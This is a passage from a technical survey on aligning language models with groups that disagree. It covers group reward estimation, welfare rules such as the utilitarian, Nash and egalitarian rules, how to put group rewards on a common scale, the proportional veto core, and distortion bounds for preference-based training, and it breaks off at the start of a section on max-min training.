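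When Ding and colleagues doubled the target group's weight without prioritizing low scores, the group's score rose by 9 to 10 points across the four main collections, but the group took more than a third of the budget. Adding the priority for low scores recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the lowest-scoring tenth.

They also prove that spending the budget to maximize the average score can leave a group below a required minimum, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. They show that if the groups don't overlap, there is always a choice of group weights for which an allocation that meets all the minimums is optimal.

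The target group's four-point advantage in the training data mostly disappeared once Ding and colleagues trained a model on that data, perhaps because a single model learns from everyone's data at once. In the two collections where they varied the priorities, each measure of the trained model's predictions changed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing comparisons better made a larger difference, at least 0.37 points over random selection. Training with 20% true labels gave 75% to 86% of the improvement in average prediction that a full set of true labels would have given.

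AI models, not real people, generated the preference labels in these collections. The method can also underestimate errors that all the models share. Suppose that every model predicts a 90% chance that a persona prefers the first response, when the true chance is 10%. The method would estimate an expected squared error of 0.09, but the actual figure is 0.73. It would therefore tend to use its budget elsewhere, and the models could remain wrong about a group for which they all make the same error. With perfect knowledge of the labels, the same budget would have brought the average score in the African collection to almost 97%, so there is considerable room for better estimates.

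### Disagreement within a group

A reward function learned for a group still pools the preferences of its members, so when they disagree, the problems of pooling recur on a smaller scale.

Suppose 70% of a group's comparisons come from members who give A a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other 30% come from members with the opposite rewards. The group picks A over C about 59% of the time, so the fitted reward for A is only 0.37 higher than for C, although every member puts the two a full point apart. If the group were evenly split, it would have no influence on the choice between A and C. A second group that preferred C could then decide it, even though C is the worst response for half of the first group.

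Collecting more data does not help, because the confidence set measures uncertainty from having few comparisons, not disagreement between members. With more data, it shrinks around the averaged reward. It may even be too narrow, because the bound that Zhong and colleagues prove depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of people. A thousand comparisons from five nurses may give a precise estimate of what those five want but a poor estimate of what nurses in general want.

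A reward function may be unable to represent a divided group's preferences. For example, a group might consist of three equal subgroups that rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the group would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Zhong and colleagues offer an alternative that drops rewards and records, for each pair of responses, how often each group prefers one to the other. But their analysis assumes a fixed, finite list of prompts and responses that people have compared repeatedly, whereas a chatbot's text is open-ended.

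If developers know who made each comparison, they can look for divisions within a group by running expectation-maximization on its comparisons and checking whether two reward functions predict new choices better than one. Splitting the group removes some of the averaging across its members but leaves fewer comparisons for each part. With two equal halves, each half's reward function would have about 1.4 times the estimation error of the whole group's, so a split is only worthwhile if the halves differ by more than the extra noise.

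## Rules for balancing the groups' values

Once developers have a reward function for each group, they still need a welfare function to choose between policies that favour different groups.

### A family of averages

The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules all belong to one family, the power means. For group values V₁, V₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, welfare is

W = (w₁ · V₁^k + w₂ · V₂^k + …)^(1/k), with k ≤ 1

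At k = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average, which is the utilitarian rule. As k approaches 0, it becomes the weighted geometric mean, V₁^w₁ · V₂^w₂ · …, which is the Nash rule. As k falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest value regardless of the weights, which is the egalitarian rule. With equal weights, the value vector (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 under the three rules.

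The exponent k determines how much more a gain counts when it goes to a worse-off group. A small gain to a group with value V counts in proportion to w · V^(k−1). Under the utilitarian rule V drops out, so gains to equally weighted groups count the same however well off the groups are. Under the Nash rule, a gain to a group at 0.2 counts four times as much as the same gain to an equally weighted group at 0.8, and at k = −1 it counts sixteen times as much.

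*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) traces the family to axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Monotonicity means that raising a group's value never lowers welfare. Symmetry means that swapping two groups' values changes nothing, which holds only with equal weights. Scale invariance means that multiplying every group's value by the same number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Another standard axiom is that a group with the same value under two policies does not affect which ranks higher. The limit k ≤ 1 comes from a fairness requirement that moving value from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions or changing the total, must not lower welfare. This fails at k = 2, where moving from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers welfare from 0.71 to 0.5.

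### Prices in a divided population

Suppose group 1 now makes up 80% of the population in the A-B-C example and group 2 makes up 20%, with weights that match these shares and, for now, no KL penalty. A policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has the value vector (p, 1 − p). Mixing in B adds no new value vectors because B lies on the same line, so the two groups' values always sum to 1.

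The utilitarian rule maximizes 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which rises until p = 1. The Nash rule maximizes p^0.8 · (1 − p)^0.2, which peaks at p = 0.8, where 0.8/p equals 0.2/(1 − p). The egalitarian rule makes the two groups' values equal, which gives p = 0.5. Other exponents give values of p in between.

| Rule | k | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
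| In between | 1/2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Nash | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| In between | −1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Egalitarian | −∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Protecting the smaller group therefore lowers the population's average reward by 0.12 under the Nash rule and by 0.30 under the egalitarian rule. A utilitarian would object that for each member of group 2 who gains a point, four members of group 1 lose one. A defender of the Nash rule would answer that the utilitarian policy gives a fifth of the population its worst outcome every time.

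The weights matter as much as the exponent. Zhong and colleagues give every group equal weight, whatever its size, and describe this as a normative choice. With equal weights, the Nash rule would pick (0.5, 0.5) here, and the utilitarian rule would rank all the policies on the line equally.

The sacrifices each rule requires also depend on the available compromises. If B were worth 0.9 to each group, all three rules would always choose it, and protecting group 2 would require no sacrifice.

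### Harsanyi's argument for adding values up

The best-known argument for weighted sums is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training language models on the sum of users' utilities. The theorem has three main conditions.

- Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
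- Society's ranking of lotteries also follows the axioms of expected utility, and it treats people symmetrically.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

The third condition means that society's ranking can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. The second means that the value of a coin flip between two policies must be halfway between the values of the two policies. Only weighted sums of the utilities, plus a constant, always have this property, and symmetry makes the weights equal. Counting each person equally means weighting each group by its share of the population, as in the table above.

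The Nash and egalitarian rules break the second condition. With two equal groups, both rules score "always A" and "always C" at 0 but a coin flip between them at 0.5. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may reasonably have this preference, because the coin flip gives the second person a chance that "always A" does not. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that one group still ends up with 0 after the flip. A planner who valued the chance itself would also have a reason to flip again whenever the coin came up A.

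Another reply, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is that the utilities in the theorem only describe people's choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. If wellbeing is some other function of those utilities, adding them up is not the same as adding up wellbeing. Equal weights also mean little until somebody decides how one person's units compare with another's, a problem the next section discusses.

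In RLHF, the theorem supports adding up group rewards only if those rewards also describe how people would choose between gambles. Annotators compare responses, not gambles over responses, and the Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how consistently people choose. Someone could choose very consistently on a trivial matter, such as spelling, without being willing to take much of a gamble over it.

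### What the Nash and egalitarian rules protect

Zhong and colleagues favour the Nash rule as a compromise because it rewards gains to anyone but is sensitive to low values. Another, more specific defence is based on what groups could claim for themselves if any coalition could control a share of the policy's probability equal to its share of the population. A policy is in the core if no coalition could use its share to make one member better off without making another worse off.

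In the 80/20 example, group 2 could use its 20% to produce C and get a value of 0.2, so it would reject the utilitarian policy, which gives it 0. Group 1 could use its 80% to produce A and get 0.8, so it would reject the egalitarian policy, which gives it 0.5. The only policy that neither group would reject is the Nash one, (0.8, 0.2). The coalitions are hypothetical, since users can't actually take control of their share of a chatbot's probability.

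*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies this idea to statements written on behalf of people who disagree. It represents each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and measures a statement's value to the person by the probability the model gives it. Over any fixed list of statements, the Nash lottery, which maximizes the product of everyone's expected values, is always in the core. In a simulation with 81 possible statements, no coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarized the participants were, while the utilitarian choice became easy for coalitions to reject as polarization grew.

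The case for the egalitarian rule draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. Blair and Larson use this rule when the group needs a single statement, because a consensus statement should be acceptable to everybody. Their method builds the statement a few words at a time and keeps the drafts to which the least satisfied participant's model assigns the highest probability.

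They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Their best search method averaged 2.87 for the least satisfied participant over three debates, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts. The search had an advantage because it optimized almost exactly this score. It is less certain that the score tracks real agreement. When Blair and Larson compared the likelihood of statements about abortion with ratings from 42 people, the correlation was positive but, by their own account, somewhat low.

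The main objection to the egalitarian rule is that it requires sacrificing any amount of one group's value for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. It ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0.49), even if the first group is 99% of the population. It also ranks (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) equally, though the second is better for one group and no worse for the other. A common fix is to break such ties by comparing the next-worst-off group.

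### What weighted sums can reach

If one policy has value vector V and another has V′, choosing the first at random for 30% of responses and the second for the rest gives the value vector 0.3V + 0.7V′. Other proportions give the other points on the line segment between V and V′, so the set of achievable value vectors is convex.

On a graph of the two groups' values, maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards, at an angle set by the weights, until it is about to leave the set of achievable values. A convex set has no dents, so the ruler can touch every Pareto-optimal point at some angle. Without randomization, the set may have dents. The weakened version of B from earlier, worth 0.4 to each group, lies in one, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects it, whatever the weights.

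Even in a convex set, a weighted sum may not single out the point that developers want. In the 80/20 example, the Pareto front is a straight line. With equal weights, every policy has the same weighted sum. Any other weights make either "always A" or "always C" the best policy, so no choice of weights selects (0.8, 0.2) alone.

The KL penalty removes these ties, but anyone who reads the weights as shares of influence can misjudge what the trained policy does. Suppose the reference model gives A and C equal probability and never produces B. At β = 0.1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the trained policy answer A about 99.8% of the time. To get A 80% of the time, developers would need weights of about 0.57 and 0.43.

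Xiong and Singh object that weighted sums can favour one objective at the expense of another. With randomization, though, any point that the Nash or egalitarian rule chooses also maximizes some weighted sum. The difference in practice is that these rules adjust the exchange rate between groups to the circumstances. At its optimum, the Nash rule behaves like a weighted sum in which each group's weight is its original weight divided by its value. In the 80/20 example, these weights are 0.8/0.8 and 0.2/0.2, which both equal 1, so a small further gain to either group counts equally. Developers who fix the weights in advance have to guess this exchange rate, but some training methods find it by maximizing a series of weighted sums.

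### Balancing averages or single answers

A coin flip between A and C treats the groups equally on average but not in any single response, so its score can depend on whether developers apply the welfare function to the groups' average values or to their values for each response.

For every rule in the family except the utilitarian one, averaging the welfare of single responses never gives a higher score than taking the welfare of the average values, and usually gives a lower one. In the 80/20 example, the Nash rule applied to each response scores A and C at 0 and B at 0.5, so it always chooses B. Applied to average values with the same weights, it chooses A 80% of the time and C 20%. Protecting group 2 therefore lowers the utilitarian score by 0.30 when the rule is applied to each response, compared with 0.12 when it is applied to average values.

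Balancing each response can also leave every group with less on average, since the per-response Nash and egalitarian rules would choose even the weakened B over the coin flip. Accepting that loss makes sense if people care about each answer. A public consensus statement appears once, so nobody benefits from the statements that the coin flip might have produced instead. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may prefer the higher average.

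A group's value is also an average over prompts, so even a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt can favour group 1 on medical questions and compensate group 2 on cooking questions. This counts as a fair exchange under a welfare function applied to the average values, but members of group 2 who only ask about medicine may disagree. Developers can prevent such exchanges by applying the welfare function separately to each prompt or type of prompt, but this also rules out exchanges that both groups might have welcomed.

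### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

Developers can set a floor on one group's value and maximize another objective subject to that floor, instead of scoring the whole value vector. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximizes a target population's reward, minus the KL penalty, while requiring a protected group's expected reward to meet a minimum. In the 80/20 example, with group 2 protected and no penalty, a floor of 0.2 gives (0.8, 0.2), the same result as the Nash rule. A floor of 0.3 gives (0.7, 0.3) and lowers the population average to 0.62.

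Because the set of policies is convex, developers can meet the floor by maximizing a weighted sum, R₁ + λR₂, minus the penalty. They raise λ if the protected group falls below the floor and lower it, to zero if necessary, if the group is above the floor. With the penalty included, there is exactly one best policy, provided that some policy exceeds the floor. The final λ is the rate at which the target population's objective falls as the floor rises.

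Stakeholders may find a floor easier to argue about than an exponent. But once the protected group reaches its minimum, further gains to that group don't count toward this objective. Several floors may also be impossible to meet at the same time, as when both groups in the example demand 0.6. Latham and Moharrami stress that their guarantee covers an average over a fixed distribution of prompts and doesn't apply to each prompt or response. An absolute floor also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. To avoid this, they suggest requiring an improvement over the reference model instead, though that guarantees something different.

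Xiong and Singh let each group set its own requirement by choosing weights for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, an exponent for combining them, and a minimum score. They then train a policy to satisfy every group, or to come as close as possible if no policy can. This combines attribute rewards with a balance between groups, as Vamplew and colleagues had proposed.

A more ambitious guarantee compares each group's value with the best value that group could have had. No collective policy can bring both groups close to their best values in the A-B-C example. But a group-conditioned policy can give each group a value of 1 by answering A to group 1 and C to group 2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups, where a user may belong to several groups but receives only one answer. The paper's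 algorithm needs just one comparison from each user.

The guarantee is a bound on each group's distortion, which is the group's benchmark divided by the average utility it gets from the trained policy. The benchmark is the average utility the group would get from the fixed lottery over responses that is best for that group alone. The bound depends on how reliably people choose the response they value more. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. If people pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time, the bound approaches 1.08 as data accumulates, so each group gets at least 92% of its benchmark. If they do so 99.3% of the time, the bound is 2.53 and the guarantee falls to 39%, because near-certain choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the policy may use, the distortion approaches 1.

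Giving each group its own answers removes the need to balance the groups' values only if each group cares solely about the answers it receives. The conflict returns if one group objects to what the chatbot tells another, or if everyone has to receive the same statement.

### Equal shares in the decision

All the rules so far are based on what people get from a policy. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) proposes equalizing people's influence instead. It cites research on procedural justice, including the case of a woman who left court angry because the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her evidence.

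Procedural fairness is defined here for a multi-agent bandit, where a system repeatedly picks from a fixed list of options and each pick rewards everybody, though by different amounts. A policy sets the probability of picking each option, and a person's decision share is the total probability it gives to that person's favourites. The policy is procedurally fair if its probability can be divided into equal portions, one per person, with each portion going only to that person's favourites.

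Suppose there are two options. Two people value the first at 1 and the second at 0, and a third person has the opposite preferences. Procedural fairness picks the first option two thirds of the time, the rule that equalizes outcomes picks it half the time, and the utilitarian rule always picks it. In the 80/20 example, procedural fairness picks A 80% of the time and C 20%, as the Nash rule does.

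The two rules differ when one person has a good second choice. In another example from Caiata and colleagues, the first person values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0.99, while the second person values them at 0 and 1. The Nash rule always picks option 2, which gives the first person 0.99 and the second 1. They object that this gives the first person no share in the decision. Their rule picks each option half the time, which raises the first person's average value by 0.005 and lowers the second's by 0.5.

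They accept this loss because they treat representation as valuable in itself. The same principle can leave everybody worse off. If B were worth 0.9 to two equal groups, procedural fairness would still alternate between A and C and give each group 0.5, because B is nobody's favourite. Caiata and colleagues acknowledge that a coalition may prefer such a compromise, but they count it as giving up representation for a better outcome. People who would agree on B may not accept that a fair procedure should rule it out.

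In 7,776 simulated cases the losses were much smaller. Procedurally fair policies achieved 97% of the highest possible total utility on average, whereas utilitarian policies scored 0.78 out of 1 for procedural fairness and Nash policies scored 0.82. In another case, built from 50 real voters' rankings of four options, the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the highest total and the Nash policy 99%. The sizes of these losses depend on the rewards the experimenters assigned to each rank.

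None of these tests involved a language model, and the definition would be hard to apply to one. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in countless ways, and a person's favourite might be a single wording that the model almost never produces. Developers would first have to group responses into a short list of options, and how they did so would affect which people counted as having the same favourite.

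## Putting the groups' rewards on a common scale

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a unit of reward to mean the same thing for every group. The Nash rule doesn't, but like the egalitarian rule it needs a meaningful zero point. Comparisons alone don't provide a common unit or a zero point.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Each group's reward has an arbitrary zero point, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences.

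The size of a point is also uncertain. Suppose members of group m pick y₁ over y₂ with probability

σ(bₘ · (uₘ(y₁) − uₘ(y₂)))

where uₘ is how much they value a response and bₘ is how consistently they choose. Only the product of bₘ and the difference in value affects the data, so the fitted reward is bₘ · uₘ plus a constant. If members pick A over C 73% of the time, they may care a little and judge carefully, or care a lot and judge carelessly. Professional annotators who read everything twice could end up with larger fitted rewards than hurried volunteers who value the responses identically.

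*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model appears to settle the scale only because it assumes a fixed amount of noise. How consistently people choose can also vary from one pair of responses to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if people's attention and default leanings may differ between pairs, any rewards can fit the same choice probabilities, so more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

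For a single group, the scale of the rewards hardly matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour and differ only in their units. But when the utilitarian rule adds two groups' values, the units determine how large a gain to one group makes up for a loss to the other.

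### How the units change the outcome

In the A-B-C example without a KL penalty, the two groups' values sum to 1, and the egalitarian rule gives (0.5, 0.5). Suppose group 2's reward were twice as large, which might only mean that its members choose more consistently. A policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise would then appear to be worth p to group 1 and 2(1 − p) to group 2. These values are equal at p = 2/3, so the rule would give (2/3, 1/3) in the original units, with group 2 getting less because it appears better off.

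The utilitarian rule reacts the other way. With equal weights, it ranked all these policies equally before the doubling. Now moving from A towards C gives group 2 two points for every point group 1 loses, so the rule always picks C. The Nash outcome doesn't change, because doubling one group's values multiplies every policy's Nash welfare by the same factor.

The Nash rule is sensitive to the zero point instead. When group 1 is 80% of the population and the weights match the groups' shares, the Nash outcome is (0.8, 0.2). If developers add 1 to both groups' rewards, the rule maximizes (1 + p)^0.8 · (2 − p)^0.2, which is still rising at p = 1, so the outcome becomes (1, 0). Adding 1/3 would produce the same outcome.

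This happens because the Nash rule works with ratios. With equal weights, a small gain counts four times as much for a group at 0.2 as for one at 0.8. If developers add 10 to both values, the same gain counts only 6% more for the lower group. With a large enough constant, the Nash rule behaves almost like the utilitarian one.

| Change to the rewards | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
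| Multiply one group's rewards | Can change the outcome | No effect | Can change the outcome |
| Add a constant to one group's rewards | No effect | Can change the outcome | Can change the outcome |
| Add the same constant to all groups' rewards | No effect | Can change the outcome | No effect |

The Nash rule needs positive values, so Zhong and colleagues include a constant C in their reward model that is larger than the rest of the reward can be in absolute value. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy, and their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. A larger C also moves the result towards the utilitarian rule, so a developer who picks a large C to be safe would be making that shift, perhaps without realizing it.

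### Normalizing each group's rewards

One remedy, range normalization, is to rescale each group's values so that its worst policy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. This assumes that the gap between worst and best matters equally to every group. If one group cares only about a chatbot's tone and another needs the chatbot to get drug doses right, their stakes count equally.

The range can also depend on responses that nobody would choose. Suppose the chatbot could produce a fourth response, an insult worth −9 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Group 1's range now runs from −9 to 1, so after normalization C is worth 0.9 to it and A is worth 1. Group 1 now appears to do well with any of the original three responses, so the egalitarian rule gives A only about 9% of the time, down from 50%, even though the policy never uses the insult.

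Developers who train on several rewards more often subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Their rewards are mostly attribute rewards, but these raise the same problem of scale. *RVPO* (2026) explains that when developers sum raw rewards, those with naturally large variances dominate. In an experiment in *Two is better than one* (2026), one of two raw rewards had roughly ten times the other's weight in the training signal. The paper addressed this by normalizing each reward over the responses sampled for the same prompt.

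Normalizing each group's rewards separately for each prompt would erase differences in how much the groups care about that prompt. Suppose the model samples two responses. Group 1 prefers the first by 0.1, and group 2 prefers the second by 3. After normalization, each group scores its preferred response +1 and the other −1, so both responses total 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out this division improved the quality and diversity of responses when training used a Bradley-Terry-style reward.

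*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from the starting model's outputs and keeps them fixed. For group rewards, this would preserve differences between prompts, but the scale would depend on what the starting model writes. If that model rarely produced the responses group 2 feels strongly about, group 2's standard deviation would be small, and normalization would inflate its milder preferences.

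Other kinds of questions can provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds the probability that a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, which is enough to determine both the reward and the noise. With several groups, the thresholds might be "acceptable" and "excellent", and the groups' rewards would be comparable to the extent that the groups mean the same thing by those words.

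### Measuring gains over the reference model

Another approach subtracts the value of the reference model's responses from each group's value. Any constant in the group's reward cancels out, so the zero point no longer matters. Choosing a policy then becomes a bargaining problem, in which several parties divide the gains over what they would get without an agreement.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes three solutions. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

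Multiplying one group's reward can still change the egalitarian solution, but it doesn't affect the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If the fallback in the A-B-C example is worth 0 to both groups, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.5, 0.5) even after developers double group 2's reward. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each group's best possible outcome, so it shares some of the problems of range normalization. The Nash solution doesn't have this dependence. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists independence of irrelevant alternatives among the Nash solution's defining properties, which means that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the solution unchanged.

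The Nash solution therefore needs neither a common zero point nor a common scale, but it does need the reference model to be a fair starting point. Suppose the reference model gives vague answers worth 0.3 to group 1 and 0.1 to group 2. With equal weights, the Nash solution maximizes (p − 0.3) · (0.9 − p), which gives p = 0.6, a value of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2. Both groups gain 0.3, so group 1 keeps its lead of 0.2. If the reference model already served one group better, perhaps because that group wrote more of its training text, bargaining would preserve that advantage in the trained policy.

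The groups may also have nothing to bargain over. If the reference model answers A 60% of the time and C 40%, no policy in the example helps one group without hurting the other, so the outcome stays at (0.6, 0.4).

### Using only rankings

A method that uses only each group's ranking of policies avoids both problems, since shifting or stretching a reward function doesn't change the ranking. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops such a method for decision problems with a known, finite set of situations and actions.

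Voting rules normally count how many candidates a voter ranks below a given one, but there are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, and these points form a solid shape. A voter's score for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume that the voter ranks below it. This is the chance that the voter prefers the policy to one drawn uniformly at random from the shape.

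For a single prompt with responses A, B and C, the possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner. Group 1 ranks "always A" above every other policy and "always B" above half of them. If a policy's value to a group is v, the group ranks a fraction 2v² of all policies below it when v is at most 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − v)² when v is larger. A policy worth 0.8 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2 therefore beats 92% of policies for group 1 and 8% for group 2, and doubling group 2's reward changes neither figure.

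Developers can apply ordinary voting rules to these shares. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total share. An egalitarian rule, quantile fairness, maximizes the lowest share. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many voters there are, some policy always beats at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies in every voter's ranking. The policy at the shape's centre of gravity achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

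The proportional veto core, introduced by the economist Hervé Moulin in 1981, gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 20% of the voters can block a policy if its members all prefer more than 80% of policies to it. For a coalition with 60% of the voters, the threshold is 40%. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block.

In the 80/20 version of the A-B-C example, group 2 can block any policy that it ranks above less than 20% of the others, which rules out policies worth less than about 0.32 to it. Group 1 can block any policy that it ranks above less than 80% of the others, which rules out policies worth less than about 0.68 to it. The only value vector that neither group can block is (0.68, 0.32), which lies between the Nash outcome and the egalitarian one.

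Finding a policy in the core is fairly simple. Each of n voters in turn removes the part of the remaining shape they like least, roughly 1/n of the original volume. Any policy that survives is in the core, up to a small margin of error. The core is never empty, but it can be large. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) shows that with many voters, few candidates and random rankings, it contains half the candidates on average. Alamdari and colleagues choose among the surviving policies by maximizing total welfare, so that last step depends on a scale again.

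In their experiment, the task was to monitor five warehouses for incidents while checking only one at a time. In the version below, five simulated agents each cared about a different warehouse, and the experimenters multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor from 0.25 to 5. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so higher is better.

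| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda, using shares | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest minimum share | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Mismatched scales clearly hurt the utilitarian and egalitarian rules badly. Those rules used raw returns, while the two measures use returns normalized to each agent's range. Alamdari and colleagues don't report how the rules would do on normalized returns, so the experiment doesn't show that rankings work better than normalization.

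Measuring shares also makes the result depend on how developers list the options. Removing B from the 80/20 example leaves every value vector achievable, because mixtures of A and C can produce them all. But it turns the triangle into a line and moves the veto core from (0.68, 0.32) to (0.8, 0.2). With a chatbot, every extra wording of the same answer would change the shares. Alamdari and colleagues also say their algorithms need further advances to handle more than thousands of agents, situations and actions, so the algorithms cannot be applied directly to language models.

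In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) adapt the veto core to written statements, of which there are infinitely many. Their algorithm samples statements and voters, and with high probability returns a statement in the approximate core. The number of queries it needs matches a lower bound they prove for any algorithm. The share of statements each veto covers here depends on the distribution that supplies them, so if a language model writes the statements, its tendencies help determine that share.

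### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Rankings don't record how strong each preference is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility developers can lose when they have only comparisons to work with. It measures this loss by distortion, which it defines as the best achievable average utility for the whole population divided by the average utility the trained policy delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations.

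They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale and that everyone chooses with the same consistency b. The scale problem between groups is therefore already solved in their setting. What remains is that the comparisons are anonymous and come from people who disagree. With one comparison per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

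when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data. This is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.53 at b = 5, the same bounds that Brodkey and colleagues guarantee within each group.

A population like the one in their proof shows where the loss comes from. Let b be 5, and suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, two and a half times that of any other. But each person in the majority picks an ordinary response over the special one 51.2% of the time, and these slight preferences offset the minority's near-certain votes. Every pair of responses splits 50-50, so no method can identify the special response except by luck.

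Weak preferences influence the vote more per unit of utility than strong ones. A majority member's preference of 0.01 moves that person's choice probability by 1.2 percentage points, or about 125 points per unit. A minority member's preference of 1 moves it by 49 points, or 49 points per unit. The ratio of these rates is the 2.53 in the formula.

The loss grows with b because choices become nearly deterministic. At b = 50, even a preference of 0.1 produces almost the same choice every time, so the comparisons show which response each person prefers but almost nothing about how strongly. When b is small, people make more mistakes, but fewer when their preferences are stronger, so the vote shares give information about the strength of those preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that, in reward learning generally, comparisons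 can reveal the sizes of reward differences when choices are noisy, but only their order when choices are noiseless. However, developers need more comparisons when choices are noisy.

Gölz and colleagues show that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible factor. The method is related to the Nash welfare rule only in being named after the mathematician John Nash. It does not use a reward function. Instead, it treats training as a game in which two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response more people prefer wins. The method looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. That policy must at least tie with the one that has the highest average utility, and when two policies tie, their average utilities can differ by at most the factor above. The guarantee holds for any reference model and however tightly developers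 restrict divergence from it.

Standard preference training with a pooled reward has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on divergence from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the best factor, or about 6.4 at b = 5. For large b, its worst case is at least about b. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially in b. The following example with b = 5, built the same way as the paper's, shows how.

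| Response | Utility to 97.5% of people | Utility to 2.5% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve Z. X wins 3.0% of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 3.1%, so the pooled reward ranks Y above X. This would be harmless if the policy could choose Z. But if the reference model almost never produces Z, the limit on divergence from that model leaves the policy only X and Y to choose between. Training then favors Y, though its average value is just over an eighth of X's.

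The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match, which is roughly the case when developers collect comparisons of the model's own outputs. They consider the best factor quite reasonable as a worst case. If people pick the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons, b is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34.

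More information about each person can improve on these bounds. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task. These reveal the user's choice probabilities, and therefore the differences in utility behind them. Group labels provide similar information when the members of a group agree. With enough comparisons, each group's fitted reward then matches its utilities up to a constant. Constants don't affect the utilitarian choice, so the distortion falls to 1. When members disagree, some distortion remains within the group.

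Removing the distortion this way still works only if the groups choose equally consistently. If group 2's members are twice as consistent as group 1's, their fitted rewards come out twice as large, and the utilitarian rule gives them twice the weight. Members could also produce this effect on purpose by always choosing the same way, even when they hardly care.

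## Training one policy against several rewards

Under the utilitarian rule, developers average the groups' rewards for each response and train on the result as usual. The other rules depend on each group's average reward across the policy's responses, which can't be calculated from a single response, so training has to track each group's average separately as the model changes.

### The max-min loop

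Chakraborty and colleagues train a policy for the egalitarian rule by maximizing

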